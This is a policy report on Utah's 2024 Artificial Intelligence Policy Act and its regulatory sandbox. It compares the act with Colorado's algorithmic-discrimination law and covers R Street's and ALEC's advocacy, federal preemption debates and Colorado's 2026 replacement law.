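# R Street and Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act as a Model for Other States

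## What Utah and Colorado enacted in 2024

Utah and Colorado were the first two states to enact major consumer-protection laws on artificial intelligence, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. In October 2024, Adam Thierer and the policy analyst Neil Chilson recommended a model bill with a program like Utah's as an alternative to measures like Colorado's, in the R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*. Thierer is a senior fellow at R Street, a think tank in Washington, D.C., and has covered technology policy since 1991, according to the institute's *Adam Thierer* page. R Street's mission is to support free markets and limited, effective government, according to its *About R Street* page.

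Colorado put duties on companies whose AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Utah mostly created an institution, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* calls its model "lighter-touch" for that reason.

### Utah's Office and learning laboratory

The Utah AI Policy Act began as Senate Bill 149. The state House passed it 73 to 0, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), and the governor signed it on 13 March 2024. The enrolled text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), is 18 pages long, and about half of it is older consumer and privacy law with small changes. The act took effect on 1 May 2024 and included no funding.

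The Act creates an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce. The Office runs a learning laboratory, consults businesses and other interested parties about possible regulation, and writes the rules for its own program. Before 30 November each year, it reports its findings and recommended laws to a legislative committee. The Act does not let the Office ban an AI product or require a company to get a license before selling one.

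The learning laboratory is a research program that the Act created to study the risks, benefits and policy implications of AI, encourage AI development in Utah, evaluate current and proposed rules with AI companies, and recommend legislation. The same agency must therefore promote the AI industry and study its risks. The Office sets the list of research subjects, called the learning agenda, and may consult other agencies, industry leaders and Utah's universities about it. Companies join by invitation or application, and the Office must consider how relevant their technology and expertise are to the agenda when choosing among them.

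### The regulatory mitigation agreement

A company in the laboratory can also ask for relief from existing rules. This makes the program a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under relaxed rules and a regulator's supervision. The 2024 text does not use the word "sandbox", though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now calls its program the AI Sandbox. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating.

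Any participant in the laboratory that uses AI in Utah, or wants to, may apply. Under the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* rule, as it stood in January 2025, the applicant pays an application fee and an annual fee, and a business must hold a registration in at least one state. It then has to show the Office that:

- it has the technical skill to develop and test the product responsibly;
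- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test;
- the product offers potentially substantial benefits to consumers, which may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement;
- it has an effective plan to monitor and minimize those risks;
- the scale, scope and length of the test are suitably limited.

The third condition is a soft one, since a company only has to show that the benefits *may* outweigh the risks.

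If the Office agrees, it signs a contract with the company and the agencies that regulate the activity. The contract must limit use, including the number and types of users and the territory, and it must list the safeguards and the exact relief. Under the 2024 definition, relief can cover when the company owes restitution to users, how long it has to fix a violation before penalties start, how large the civil fines are, and "other terms" tailored to the product. The first three reduce the consequences of breaking a rule without changing the rule itself. But the Act also refers to requirements that an agreement has "expressly waived or modified", so an agreement can suspend a rule outright, which is how the Office describes its power.

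The Act lets the Office grant relief from any state law, but only if the agency in charge of the industry also signs. The Office cannot grant relief from federal law.

An agreement could last up to 12 months and be extended once for another 12 if the company asked at least 30 days before it ended. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) later allowed two extensions. During the test, the company must immediately report any incident that harms a consumer, breaches privacy or involves unauthorized use of data. The Office can remove a company at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right to stay.

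Every legal requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies. A company that breaks one can lose its place in the program and face the ordinary civil and criminal penalties. Its customers can still sue, because the relief only covers enforcement by state agencies. Being in the program does not count as state approval of the product.

### Utah's liability and disclosure rules

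The Act's other half applies even to businesses that do not take part in the laboratory. A company that violates a statute enforced by Utah's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the false statement, committed the act or helped with it. For example, a retailer whose chatbot announces a fake liquidation sale cannot use the chatbot's role as a defense. A matching section of the criminal code allows a court to convict a person who commits an offense with the aid of generative AI, or who intentionally prompts the AI to commit it.

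A business that uses generative AI to deal with people in matters the Division regulates must tell anyone who asks that they are dealing with AI and not a human. People in regulated occupations, which are those that require a state license or certificate, must disclose this without being asked, either aloud at the start of a conversation or in an electronic message before a written exchange. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* gives accountants, psychologists and nurses as examples.

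The Division can fine a violator up to $2,500 for each violation. It can also go to court, where a judge may impose a fine of up to the same amount, issue an injunction, and order the violator to pay what it earned from the violation to the people it injured. The penalty for disobeying such an order is up to $5,000 per violation. Consumers cannot sue under the Act themselves, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*.

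A year later the legislature narrowed the disclosure duties. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires an ordinary business to disclose AI only when a customer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are dealing with it. Licensed professionals have to disclose AI only in "high-risk" interactions. These involve collecting sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data, or giving personalized advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision, such as financial, legal, medical or mental-health advice. Much of what a psychologist or a nurse does with patients would probably still qualify, so for them the change mainly exempts routine exchanges such as booking an appointment.

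The 2025 amendments also added a safe harbor. The state cannot bring an enforcement action over disclosure if the AI itself makes clear, at the start and throughout the interaction, that it is AI. The amendments did not change the fines or the rule against blaming the software.

The 2024 text set the chapter containing the Office, the laboratory and the mitigation agreements to expire on 1 May 2025. The liability and disclosure rules, which are elsewhere in the code, had no end date. Two 2025 bills, the disclosure amendments and the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027, which is also the date in the Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025). Unless legislators act again, Utah will lose its sandbox then but keep its disclosure rules.

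### Colorado's duties

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024, with reservations. *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) set its duties to begin on 1 February 2026, but legislators delayed the law and then replaced it before the duties took effect.

The Colorado AI Act targeted algorithmic discrimination. It defined this as the use of an AI system resulting in unlawful unequal treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability, religion, limited English or another protected characteristic. Because the definition covered impact as well as treatment, the act could apply to systems that nobody had designed to discriminate.

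Most of Colorado's Act applied only to "high-risk" systems, a term Utah defined differently in 2025. In Colorado, a system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected whether a Colorado resident could get a job, a home, schooling, medical care, insurance, a loan or other financial service, legal help or an essential service from the government, or the cost or terms of any of these. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in the decision and it could alter the outcome. A system could therefore be high-risk even if an employee made the final decision. Spreadsheets, calculators and spell-checkers were exempt unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

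The Act required developers, who build or substantially modify these systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The National Association of Attorneys General describes this as the first duty of its kind in any state law. Because "reasonable care" is vague, the Act gave companies some certainty about how to comply. A company that met all the Act's specific requirements, and any rules the attorney general added, would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. For most companies, then, complying with the law would in practice have meant meeting those requirements.

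A developer had to give its customers documentation describing the kind of data it had trained the system on, the system's known limits and risks of discrimination, how the developer had tested for those risks, and how to use and monitor the system. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems on its website or in a public inventory. If it learned that a system had caused or probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer. The Act did not make developers hand over trade secrets.

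Deployers had more to do. Each needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each also had to complete an impact assessment for every high-risk system, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, its risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them. The deployer also had to review each system annually for actual discrimination and report any it found to the attorney general.

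The deployer also had to tell applicants, before the decision, that it was using a high-risk system. If the decision was unfavorable, the deployer had to give them the main reasons, including how much the system had contributed and what data it had used. Applicants could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review available where technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and, as in Utah, individuals could not sue under it. Penalties ran up to $20,000 per violation, eight times Utah's figure. A company had a defense if it found and fixed the violation through its own testing, user feedback or internal review and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

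### One firm under both laws

A hypothetical company with 20 employees sells landlords a program that screens rental applicants. The program scores each applicant on income, credit record and rental history, and landlords in Salt Lake City and Denver use the score to decide whom to accept.

In Colorado the score is a substantial factor in a decision about housing, so the program is high-risk, the firm is a developer and each landlord is a deployer. The Act's exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees applied only to deployers, so it does not cover the firm. In Utah the program most likely falls outside both the liability and disclosure rules, because software that gives a landlord a score and does not converse with anyone hardly counts as generative AI.

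| Event | Utah AI Policy Act | Colorado AI Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sells the program to a landlord | No duty | The firm supplies documentation on data, limits, bias testing and proper use |
| A landlord scores an applicant | No duty | The landlord notifies the applicant before deciding |
| The landlord rejects the applicant | No duty | The landlord gives reasons and offers correction and appeal |
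| The firm finds that the program has unlawfully marked down applicants with limited English | No duty | The firm tells the attorney general and all known landlords within 90 days |
| The firm adds a chatbot for applicants | Disclosure on request, if a consumer statute covers the exchange | Disclosure to every applicant, unless the AI is obvious |

A landlord with five employees would have been exempt from some of the duties in the Colorado column. It could have skipped the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it used the software as intended, did not train it on its own data, and gave applicants any suitable impact assessment that the firm had supplied. It would still have owed applicants reasonable care, the notice, the reasons and the appeal. The exemption might have created extra work for the 20-person firm, since its smallest customers would have relied on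 its paperwork.

Fair-housing law prohibited Utah landlords from discriminating before 2024 and still does, and a rejected applicant can file a complaint under it. But the Utah AI Policy Act does not require the firm or the landlord to check for bias in advance, and it gives the applicant no way to learn that a program contributed to the refusal.

A regulatory mitigation agreement would not help the firm much either. An agreement relaxes a rule that hinders a product, and the firm can already sell its scores in Utah. It would have a reason to apply only if it wanted to add a service that a Utah rule blocks, such as one the state reserves for licensed professionals.

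## Why Thierer favored Utah's approach over Colorado's

Thierer expressed his support for Utah's approach mainly in one short article, which recommends different legislation. In October 2024, Chilson and Thierer urged states to consider the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative association of state legislators. According to ALEC, the Regulatory Transparency Project of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization, published the article. The R Street Institute also carries it on its website. Chilson and Thierer called the model bill a "welcome alternative" to heavy-handed measures in California and Colorado. They mentioned Utah once, noting that its law had a similar learning laboratory already running.

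The two texts are related, since ALEC (2024) credits Utah's law with inspiring its model. But citing Utah's laboratory as a working precedent is a narrower endorsement than recommending the whole Utah AI Policy Act, which Thierer is not known to have done in any text. The closest is a line in *The AI Terrible Ten*, which the American Consumer Institute issued with R Street in early 2026. The report credits Montana and Utah with "novel approaches to regulatory co-learning" but does not name Utah's law. It lists Colorado's law first among the worst state AI policies.

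Chilson and Thierer preferred that Congress set a national AI policy, but they doubted it would do so soon and concluded that "something like" ALEC's model was the best option left to the states.

### How ALEC's model differs from Utah's law

ALEC writes bills for legislators to introduce in their own states. Its technology task force brings together legislators, companies and policy experts, as ALEC's policy director Jake Morabito explains in *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026). ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* closely follows Utah's learning laboratory, with nearly the same purposes, definition of regulatory mitigation and five conditions for getting relief. The two texts differ more in their other provisions.

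| Part | Utah AI Policy Act as passed | ALEC model act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the office sits | Department of Commerce | Attorney general's office |
| Inventory of AI that state agencies use | None | Optional for each agency |
| Inventory of existing rules on AI | None | Required |
| Learning laboratory | Yes | Yes, with open-source projects expressly eligible |
| Mitigation agreements | 12 months, with one 12-month extension | The same |
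| Duty to disclose AI to consumers | Businesses when asked, licensed professionals unprompted | Only what the office requires of participants |
| Rule against blaming the AI | Yes | No |
| Expiry | Office and laboratory after one year (later extended to 2027) | Whole act after one year, renewable for one more |

A state that copied ALEC's model would therefore get the sandbox without the consumer rules, the half of Utah's law that applies to businesses outside the laboratory. ALEC did not object to those rules. It called Utah's transparency requirements "reasonable" and liked that they put the duty on whoever uses the AI rather than on the developer of a general-purpose model. Chilson and Thierer's article does not mention the consumer rules.

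Chilson and Thierer emphasized the two inventories. They wrote that the model would require agencies to report how they use AI, but its text states that each agency "may" do so, which makes reporting optional. A participating agency would list each system's vendor, purpose and cost, and whether the system makes decisions without a human, whether an outside party has tested it, and whether anyone has checked it for bias. Colorado required private companies to provide some of the same information.

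For the second inventory, which is mandatory, the office must review the state's existing rules on AI, judge whether each one works without impeding the technology, and identify any gaps. A gap counts only if existing law cannot prevent or redress a harm that is "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable". A state would find it hard to justify a new rule under that test before anyone had been hurt. Utah's laboratory has no such limit on the risks it may study.

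The model act also expires too early for its own program. Before the office can sign a 12-month agreement, the attorney general has to appoint a director, and the office has to write rules and choose participants. The agreement would therefore outlast the act, which expires after a year. If a participant wanted the extra 12 months, its agreement would probably outlast the renewal too.

### The case against Colorado's law

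R Street objected to Colorado's law in two articles. *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* appeared after Governor Polis signed the law in May 2024, and *Colorado's AI law sparks regret* followed in August 2025. Thierer also wrote about the law for the magazine *Reason*, arguing in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation* that the rushed law had left legislators scrambling to fix their own mistakes.

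The argument starts from existing state laws. Civil rights and consumer protection laws apply to a company whether or not it uses AI, and people injured by a product can seek further remedies in court. The Massachusetts attorney general confirmed in 2024 that the state's existing laws cover AI. The attorneys general of Connecticut and New Jersey have published similar surveys of existing law, according to the R Street Institute's March 2026 article *AI Policy Contagion*. All three are Democrats, so readers need not share R Street's politics to accept this part of the argument.

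Colorado's definition partly supports this point. The Colorado AI Act covered only *unlawful* discrimination, so it mostly added duties to look for what other laws already prohibited. The disagreement is therefore more about who has to find the bias, and when, than about whether a biased system should be legal. R Street would leave that task to regulators and courts once there is evidence of harm. It called Colorado's approach a "guilty-until-proven-innocent" standard.

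R Street drew heavily on Polis's signing statement. The governor wrote that laws against discrimination usually target intentional conduct, while Colorado's regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", and he urged legislators to reconsider that choice before the law took effect. He also warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked Congress to limit what states could impose. R Street thought the statement read like a veto notice, but Polis said he signed because he considered the law's guardrails, its limits and the long wait before it took effect adequate.

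R Street took the remark about intent as support for its own principle that regulators should judge what AI systems do and not the underlying models. The two positions don't fit together well, because Polis was objecting to Colorado's focus on results, and results are what R Street wants regulators to judge. Federal employment law had also long covered some practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, so Colorado's focus was less unusual than Polis suggested. The governor and R Street did clearly agree about the paperwork.

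R Street also doubted that companies could do what the law asked. In an August 2025 article, it described bias as inherent in systems that predict the next most probable word, and warned that training it away can tilt the outputs in another direction. It added that European Union officials were still unsure how their own AI law let companies process sensitive personal data to detect discrimination. The first point is about language models and is weaker for a program that scores rental applicants, because a company can compare the scores of different groups. The second point applies to both kinds of system, since a company can't make that comparison without knowing each applicant's group.

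The cost argument concerns small firms. An impact assessment takes roughly as much work for a product with 20 customers as for one with 20,000, so the small company pays far more per customer. A group of small AI developers told Colorado legislators before the vote that the bill would put "untenable burdens" on startups, and R Street expected open-source developers to struggle most. The argument is plausible, but R Street's two articles on Colorado don't estimate the cost in dollars or mention that the law exempted many small deployers from the assessments.

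By August 2025 R Street could also cite Colorado's difficulties with its own law. A state task force's January report had offered no concrete solution, and in May Polis and some lawmakers had recommended a delay. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, had called it "problematic" and said it needed fixing. R Street described this as buyer's remorse. It noted that California's privacy agency and New York City had also delayed enforcing narrower rules on automated decisions.

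The proposed alternative reverses the order of lawmaking. Companies release products first, legislators study any resulting harm, and only then do they write rules, in consultation with the people affected. A learning laboratory fits this order well. In Chilson and Thierer's view, relaxing a rule for one company and a limited number of users lowers the risk of experimenting and lets the state learn which regulations it needs.

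This is the best argument for the sandbox, because old rules often block new products for reasons that no longer apply. A license requirement written for human professionals is an obvious candidate for a trial. But an agreement can only test a rule that some company wants relaxed, so the sandbox would produce no evidence about bias in a product like the rental scores. The laboratory could still study that bias if the Office put it on the learning agenda.

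### What preemption would leave to Utah

Thierer also supports preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*, Thierer was the first to propose a "learning period" for AI, in 2024. That proposal would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator. Utah's Office probably would not have counted as one because it cannot ban products or require licenses. Morabito describes that office and the one in ALEC's model as advisory.

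In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (April 2025), Thierer asked Congress either to preempt state AI rules that burden interstate commerce or to pause certain new AI rules at every level of government. He argued that a pause would give small firms room to grow and policymakers time to find out which problems need regulation. This is much the same reasoning as for a sandbox, applied to the whole country. As a precedent, he cited a 2004 law that holds back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight until 2028.

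The following month, the US House of Representatives passed a version that would have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. In Frazier and Thierer's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, went through its exceptions. States could keep laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy. They could also keep requirements that treated AI and comparable non-AI systems alike. Applied to Utah's law, these exceptions would probably have worked as follows, though this is an inference and not something Frazier and Thierer wrote:

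- The mitigation agreements would have survived, because they exist to help companies deploy AI.
- The rule against blaming the AI would have survived too, since it only holds companies to the law that already applies to them.
- The disclosure duties would have been at risk, because they apply only to businesses that use AI.

Frazier and Thierer also noted that it was unclear whether the ban would reach voluntary programs at all.

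Utah's officials did not welcome the moratorium, even though it would probably have spared their sandbox. Margaret Woolley-Busse, who runs the state's Department of Commerce, told KSL NewsRadio in *As federal government seeks AI moratorium, Utah offers alternative model* (2025) that Utah's way of observing, learning and protecting the public was "the model we think should be adopted nationally". She wanted Congress to consider it instead of a ten-year pause. Her position put her at odds with one of the program's best-known outside supporters over how much freedom states should have to regulate AI.

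The moratorium failed that summer. In September, Thierer (2025) gave a House subcommittee a more detailed plan in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He proposed that Congress override state rules on the most advanced AI models, as well as state requirements for AI audits and impact assessments, which would have removed the core of Colorado's law. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws and decide how their police, schools and election offices use it. They could also run "sandboxes" and "learning labs" in sectors they already regulate.

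Thierer's support for the sandbox is consistent with his plan, since it is one of the few AI-specific programs he would leave to the states. But the plan would weaken the laboratory's other job, recommending laws. If Utah's Office studied hiring software and concluded that developers should test it for bias, the legislature could not act on the advice.

Much of the case for preemption rests on the number of state bills. Thierer told the House in April that legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, against 743 in all of 2024. Most such bills fail, but companies that operate nationally still have a lot to track. By Morabito's count, states introduced well over 1,000 in 2025 and enacted about 118. Thierer's stronger point is that one or two large states can set the rules for everyone. A company that cannot afford to build a separate product for California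 will probably sell the Californian version everywhere, so a state that prefers lighter rules, such as Utah, gets little benefit from them.

### Chatbot notices and AI therapy

R Street's March 2026 article, co-written by Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute, recommends ALEC's learning laboratories and criticizes two kinds of rules that Utah also has. It does not discuss Utah's versions, so any conflict is an inference.

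The first kind is the chatbot notice. R Street and Kolas compared mandatory notices to the cookie pop-ups that people click away without reading, and warned that the notices could interrupt people who rely on AI for help with hearing or memory. Utah's rule for ordinary businesses mostly avoids this problem because it applies only when a customer asks. But the safe harbor Utah added in 2025 gives companies a reason to show the repeated notices that R Street and Kolas criticized.

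Utah's requirement that licensed professionals, such as psychologists, disclose their use of AI is closer to the kind of rule R Street has accepted. In August 2025, R Street wrote that states may regulate how residents use AI in particular contexts, such as by requiring training for professionals who use it in sensitive work.

The second kind concerns therapy. The March 2026 article accuses Nevada and Illinois of endangering lives by effectively banning AI mental health care during a shortage of human therapists. Utah's 2025 law, HB 452, regulates mental health chatbots without banning them. Thierer's allies treat that difference as decisive. Morabito praised HB 452 for adding safeguards without limiting innovation. *AI* (2025), a presentation to Montana legislators by the Abundance Institute, where Chilson works, listed HB 452 among the state policies to follow and the Nevada and Illinois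 bans among those to avoid. R Street recommended Morabito's toolkit to legislators, so it would probably tolerate HB 452, but recommending a collection of model bills does not mean endorsing every law Morabito praises.

### Who else promoted Utah's law, and who copied it

Some of these allies went further than Thierer. The Abundance Institute's list of policies to follow includes a "State Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 149)", which combines the name of ALEC's model with the number of Utah's bill. Morabito uses Utah as the case study for the model. A February 2025 opinion article in the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, recommended Utah's law to Congress as a basis for national rules. It gave equal weight to the liability rule, which Chilson and Thierer did not, and argued that businesses will manage their AI more carefully if they can't blame it for harm.

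Later supporters were more interested in getting AI into regulated industries. In March 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) argued that AI agents can already build whole software projects because software is relatively unregulated, and that progress in the physical economy will be harder. In April, state senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored Utah's law, met AI companies and members of Utah's congressional delegation. He told the Deseret News (2026) that the companies wanted a federal version of the sandbox and that the delegation was committed to pursuing one. He thought health care was especially ready for it.

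Fewer states have followed Utah than its promoters suggest. Woolley-Busse said in June 2025 that "many states" had copied the legislation, but only 0.8% of the state AI bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) concerned sandboxes, while 11.7% concerned automated decisions and high-risk AI, the subject of Colorado's law. In 2025, Delaware's legislature asked the state's AI commission to develop a sandbox, and Texas passed a broad AI law that included one.

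Thierer did not support the Texas law, even though it included a sandbox. In the R Street Institute's *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*, he said the bill had improved but "still represents excessive regulation", and that Congress was the better place to address the subject.

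## The case for duties in advance, and what became of it

R Street expects existing civil rights law to deal with a biased AI system after it has harmed someone. Supporters of the Colorado AI Act replied that this often fails, because people who lose out on a job, a loan or a home rarely learn that the company used AI. Without knowing that, they can't complain about the software, and regulators can't easily investigate it.

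### Why supporters wanted notices and assessments

Matt Scherer, counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, made this argument to a Colorado task force in October 2024. In *Transparency and Accountability in AI-Driven Decisions*, Scherer (2024) said companies have strong incentives to hide these systems because secrecy preserves their information advantage and helps them avoid scrutiny under civil rights law. He gave two medical examples in which researchers had access to the system, which he called rare. In one, they found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm that affected millions of people. In the other, they found that a widely used sepsis prediction tool was only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

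A rejected tenant also sees only one decision. Bias in a scoring program usually shows up only when someone compares many applicants' scores, which the developer and the landlords have but the tenant does not. This is the best reason for requiring impact assessments as well as notices.

The law's sponsors argued for it on moral grounds. In Manny for Colorado's June 2024 press release, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), state representative Manny Rutinel said Colorado had to make sure that past racism, sexism and ableism "aren't propagated into our future by hidden and powerful algorithms". Attorney General Phil Weiser praised the law in the same release, but called it "problematic" a year later. The public seemed to want at least the law's disclosure requirements. Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law* (2025)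 cites its own survey of more than 2,000 adults, in which overwhelming majorities wanted explanations of AI-driven hiring decisions and a right to correct the data behind them.

R Street answers that existing law already bans biased decisions, but this doesn't explain how a rejected applicant would discover the bias. Thierer came closest to addressing this in his September 2025 testimony, when he suggested that Congress might consider "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules". He did not say whether these would include notices to applicants.

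The two sides also drew opposite lessons from New York City's law on AI in hiring. R Street took the city's delay in enforcing it as a sign that such rules are hard to follow. Scherer cited a study by academic and public interest researchers showing that companies had almost totally ignored the law. He blamed weak enforcement and a narrow definition, which covered only systems that effectively replaced or dominated human judgment. An employer could decide that a manager had the final say, even if the manager approved whatever the software recommended. Outsiders could not challenge that decision unless they knew the software existed, so Scherer argued that employers had "the unilateral ability to opt out".

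Scherer thought Colorado's broader definition would help avoid that problem. A public interest coalition of 13 groups, including the ACLU of Colorado and the state's AFL-CIO, warned that narrowing it would "eviscerate" the law. Thierer objected to the same terms because dozens of states could each define "substantial factor" or "consequential decision" differently. Both concerns are reasonable, since a broad definition makes evasion harder but also requires more companies with harmless software to comply.

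The coalition did not think Colorado's law was especially strict. Labor and consumer groups had opposed the original bill, and to them many of the provisions that industry later attacked were compromises. They wanted Colorado to ban the sale and use of discriminatory systems, whether or not the company had taken care, and to let consumers sue. They also thought the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees was too generous. Consumer Reports, a member of the coalition, was not entirely consistent about the exemption, and in 2025 cited it as evidence that the law put little burden on business. On cost, Thierer replied that "paperwork favors the powerful", a line he quoted to Congress.

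Scherer and the coalition's argument applies to Utah's sandbox, although they did not discuss the state. A landlord or employer that benefits from keeping its software hidden has no reason to apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement. The state therefore learns from companies that volunteer, which are probably not the ones Scherer was worried about.

### Whether the patchwork appeared

R Street's other main objection was that Colorado's law would spread and leave companies with conflicting state rules. In 2024 it warned that the law "could open the floodgates to AI over-regulation across the nation", as quoted in the institute's *Colorado moves first on AI regulation*.

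The feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not emerged by September 2025, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws relating directly to AI, but most were narrow. For example, 22 states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Only Colorado had put extensive duties on developers. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas narrowed its own, and bills modeled on Colorado's failed in Georgia and Illinois, according to the University of Denver.

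Fu and Phillips-Robins thought that the potential for conflict was real and that the development of AI models was the best candidate for federal rules. But they found that Congress has usually overridden state laws on a technology only when it replaced them with a federal rule, which the failed 2025 moratorium would not have done.

California and New York have since passed laws on the most advanced models. The two laws differed substantially at first, but New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's closely, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in state bills that developers should publish their safety frameworks. So far, then, states have mostly avoided contradicting each other on these models. But New York's amendment supports Thierer's separate complaint that one large state can set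 the standard for others.

Thierer may also be right about conflicting rules for chatbots. In R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, he predicted a "crazy-quilt" of state chatbot policies in 2026. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) reports that legislators in more than half the states filed dozens of chatbot safety bills in the first two months of 2026, though these are only bills.

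### How Colorado replaced its law

Colorado's legislators tried to amend the law in their regular 2025 session and failed. Governor Polis called a special session that August, but each bill proposed there also stalled. Days before the session closed, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the law, proposed delaying its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and the legislature agreed. This history comes from the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

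Polis then convened a group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. Meanwhile, the federal government was pressuring the state. A December 2025 executive order criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI challenging Colorado's law on constitutional grounds. The suit led to a pause in enforcement because the legislature was already likely to replace the law, not because a court had found it unconstitutional.

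Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old duties would have begun. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

| Part | Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that makes an important decision or is a substantial factor in it | Any automated technology that processes personal data and materially influences such a decision |
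| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Deployer's risk program, impact assessments and annual reviews | Yes | No |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Yes, including known discrimination risks | Yes, but less extensive |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of wrong data and human review after a refusal | Yes | Yes |
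| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The new law covers more kinds of software, including conventional scoring tools that might not count as AI, but slightly fewer decisions, since it drops legal services. It also addresses a problem Fu and Phillips-Robins had pointed out, that people have found it harder to sue a software supplier for discrimination than the employer or landlord who uses the software. Under SB 26-189, the developer and the deployer are each liable for their share of a violation, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. Individuals still can't sue under the law itself, and a developer is not liable if a deployer uses its product in a way the developer did not intend.

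From 2027, a Denver landlord who uses a program to score applicants will have to tell them in advance and offer human review if the score contributes to a refusal. That addresses Scherer's first complaint, that people don't know about the software. But the law no longer requires the landlord to assess the program for bias, and an applicant who learns about the score still can't compare it with other people's. Much will also depend on the attorney general's rules, which should define "materially influence." A loose definition could let companies exempt themselves, as they did in New York City.

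In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected even to this version in a proposed policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. The FTC said the new law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one and that the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices may override it. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC argued that the liability provisions pressure developers to change their models' output, possibly in ways that would break federal law.

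The FTC's objection goes further than Thierer's did. Colorado had already dropped the assessments he wanted Congress to override, and the liability provisions the FTC criticized mostly apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions. A policy statement cannot by itself strike down a state law, but it gives companies reason to doubt that the law will last.

Colorado's reversal is weak evidence about whether duties in advance work. The original duties never took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost. The available cost figures are forecasts. In an opinion article for The Colorado Sun (2026), startup founder Kyle Shannon cited an estimate that the law put $5.5 billion of the state's economic output and 30,000 jobs at risk by 2030. He also cited a business group's report that companies of all sizes were rethinking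 plans to invest in Colorado. The report is some evidence that an unpopular law can affect business before it takes effect. But Shannon had testified against the law, and companies in a lobbying fight have a reason to sound alarmed.

Colorado's legislators gave up the assessments but kept the notices and the human review, which suggests that disclosure had broader political support than compulsory bias testing. Even that is uncertain, because the state was negotiating under federal pressure, with a lawsuit under way.

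### Utah's own attempt at developer duties

In January 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286, which would have put duties on AI developers in Utah. The bill dealt with catastrophic harm and child safety, unlike Colorado's law, which deals with discrimination. The substitute text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), limited the main duties to the few companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model using at least 10^26 computing operations.

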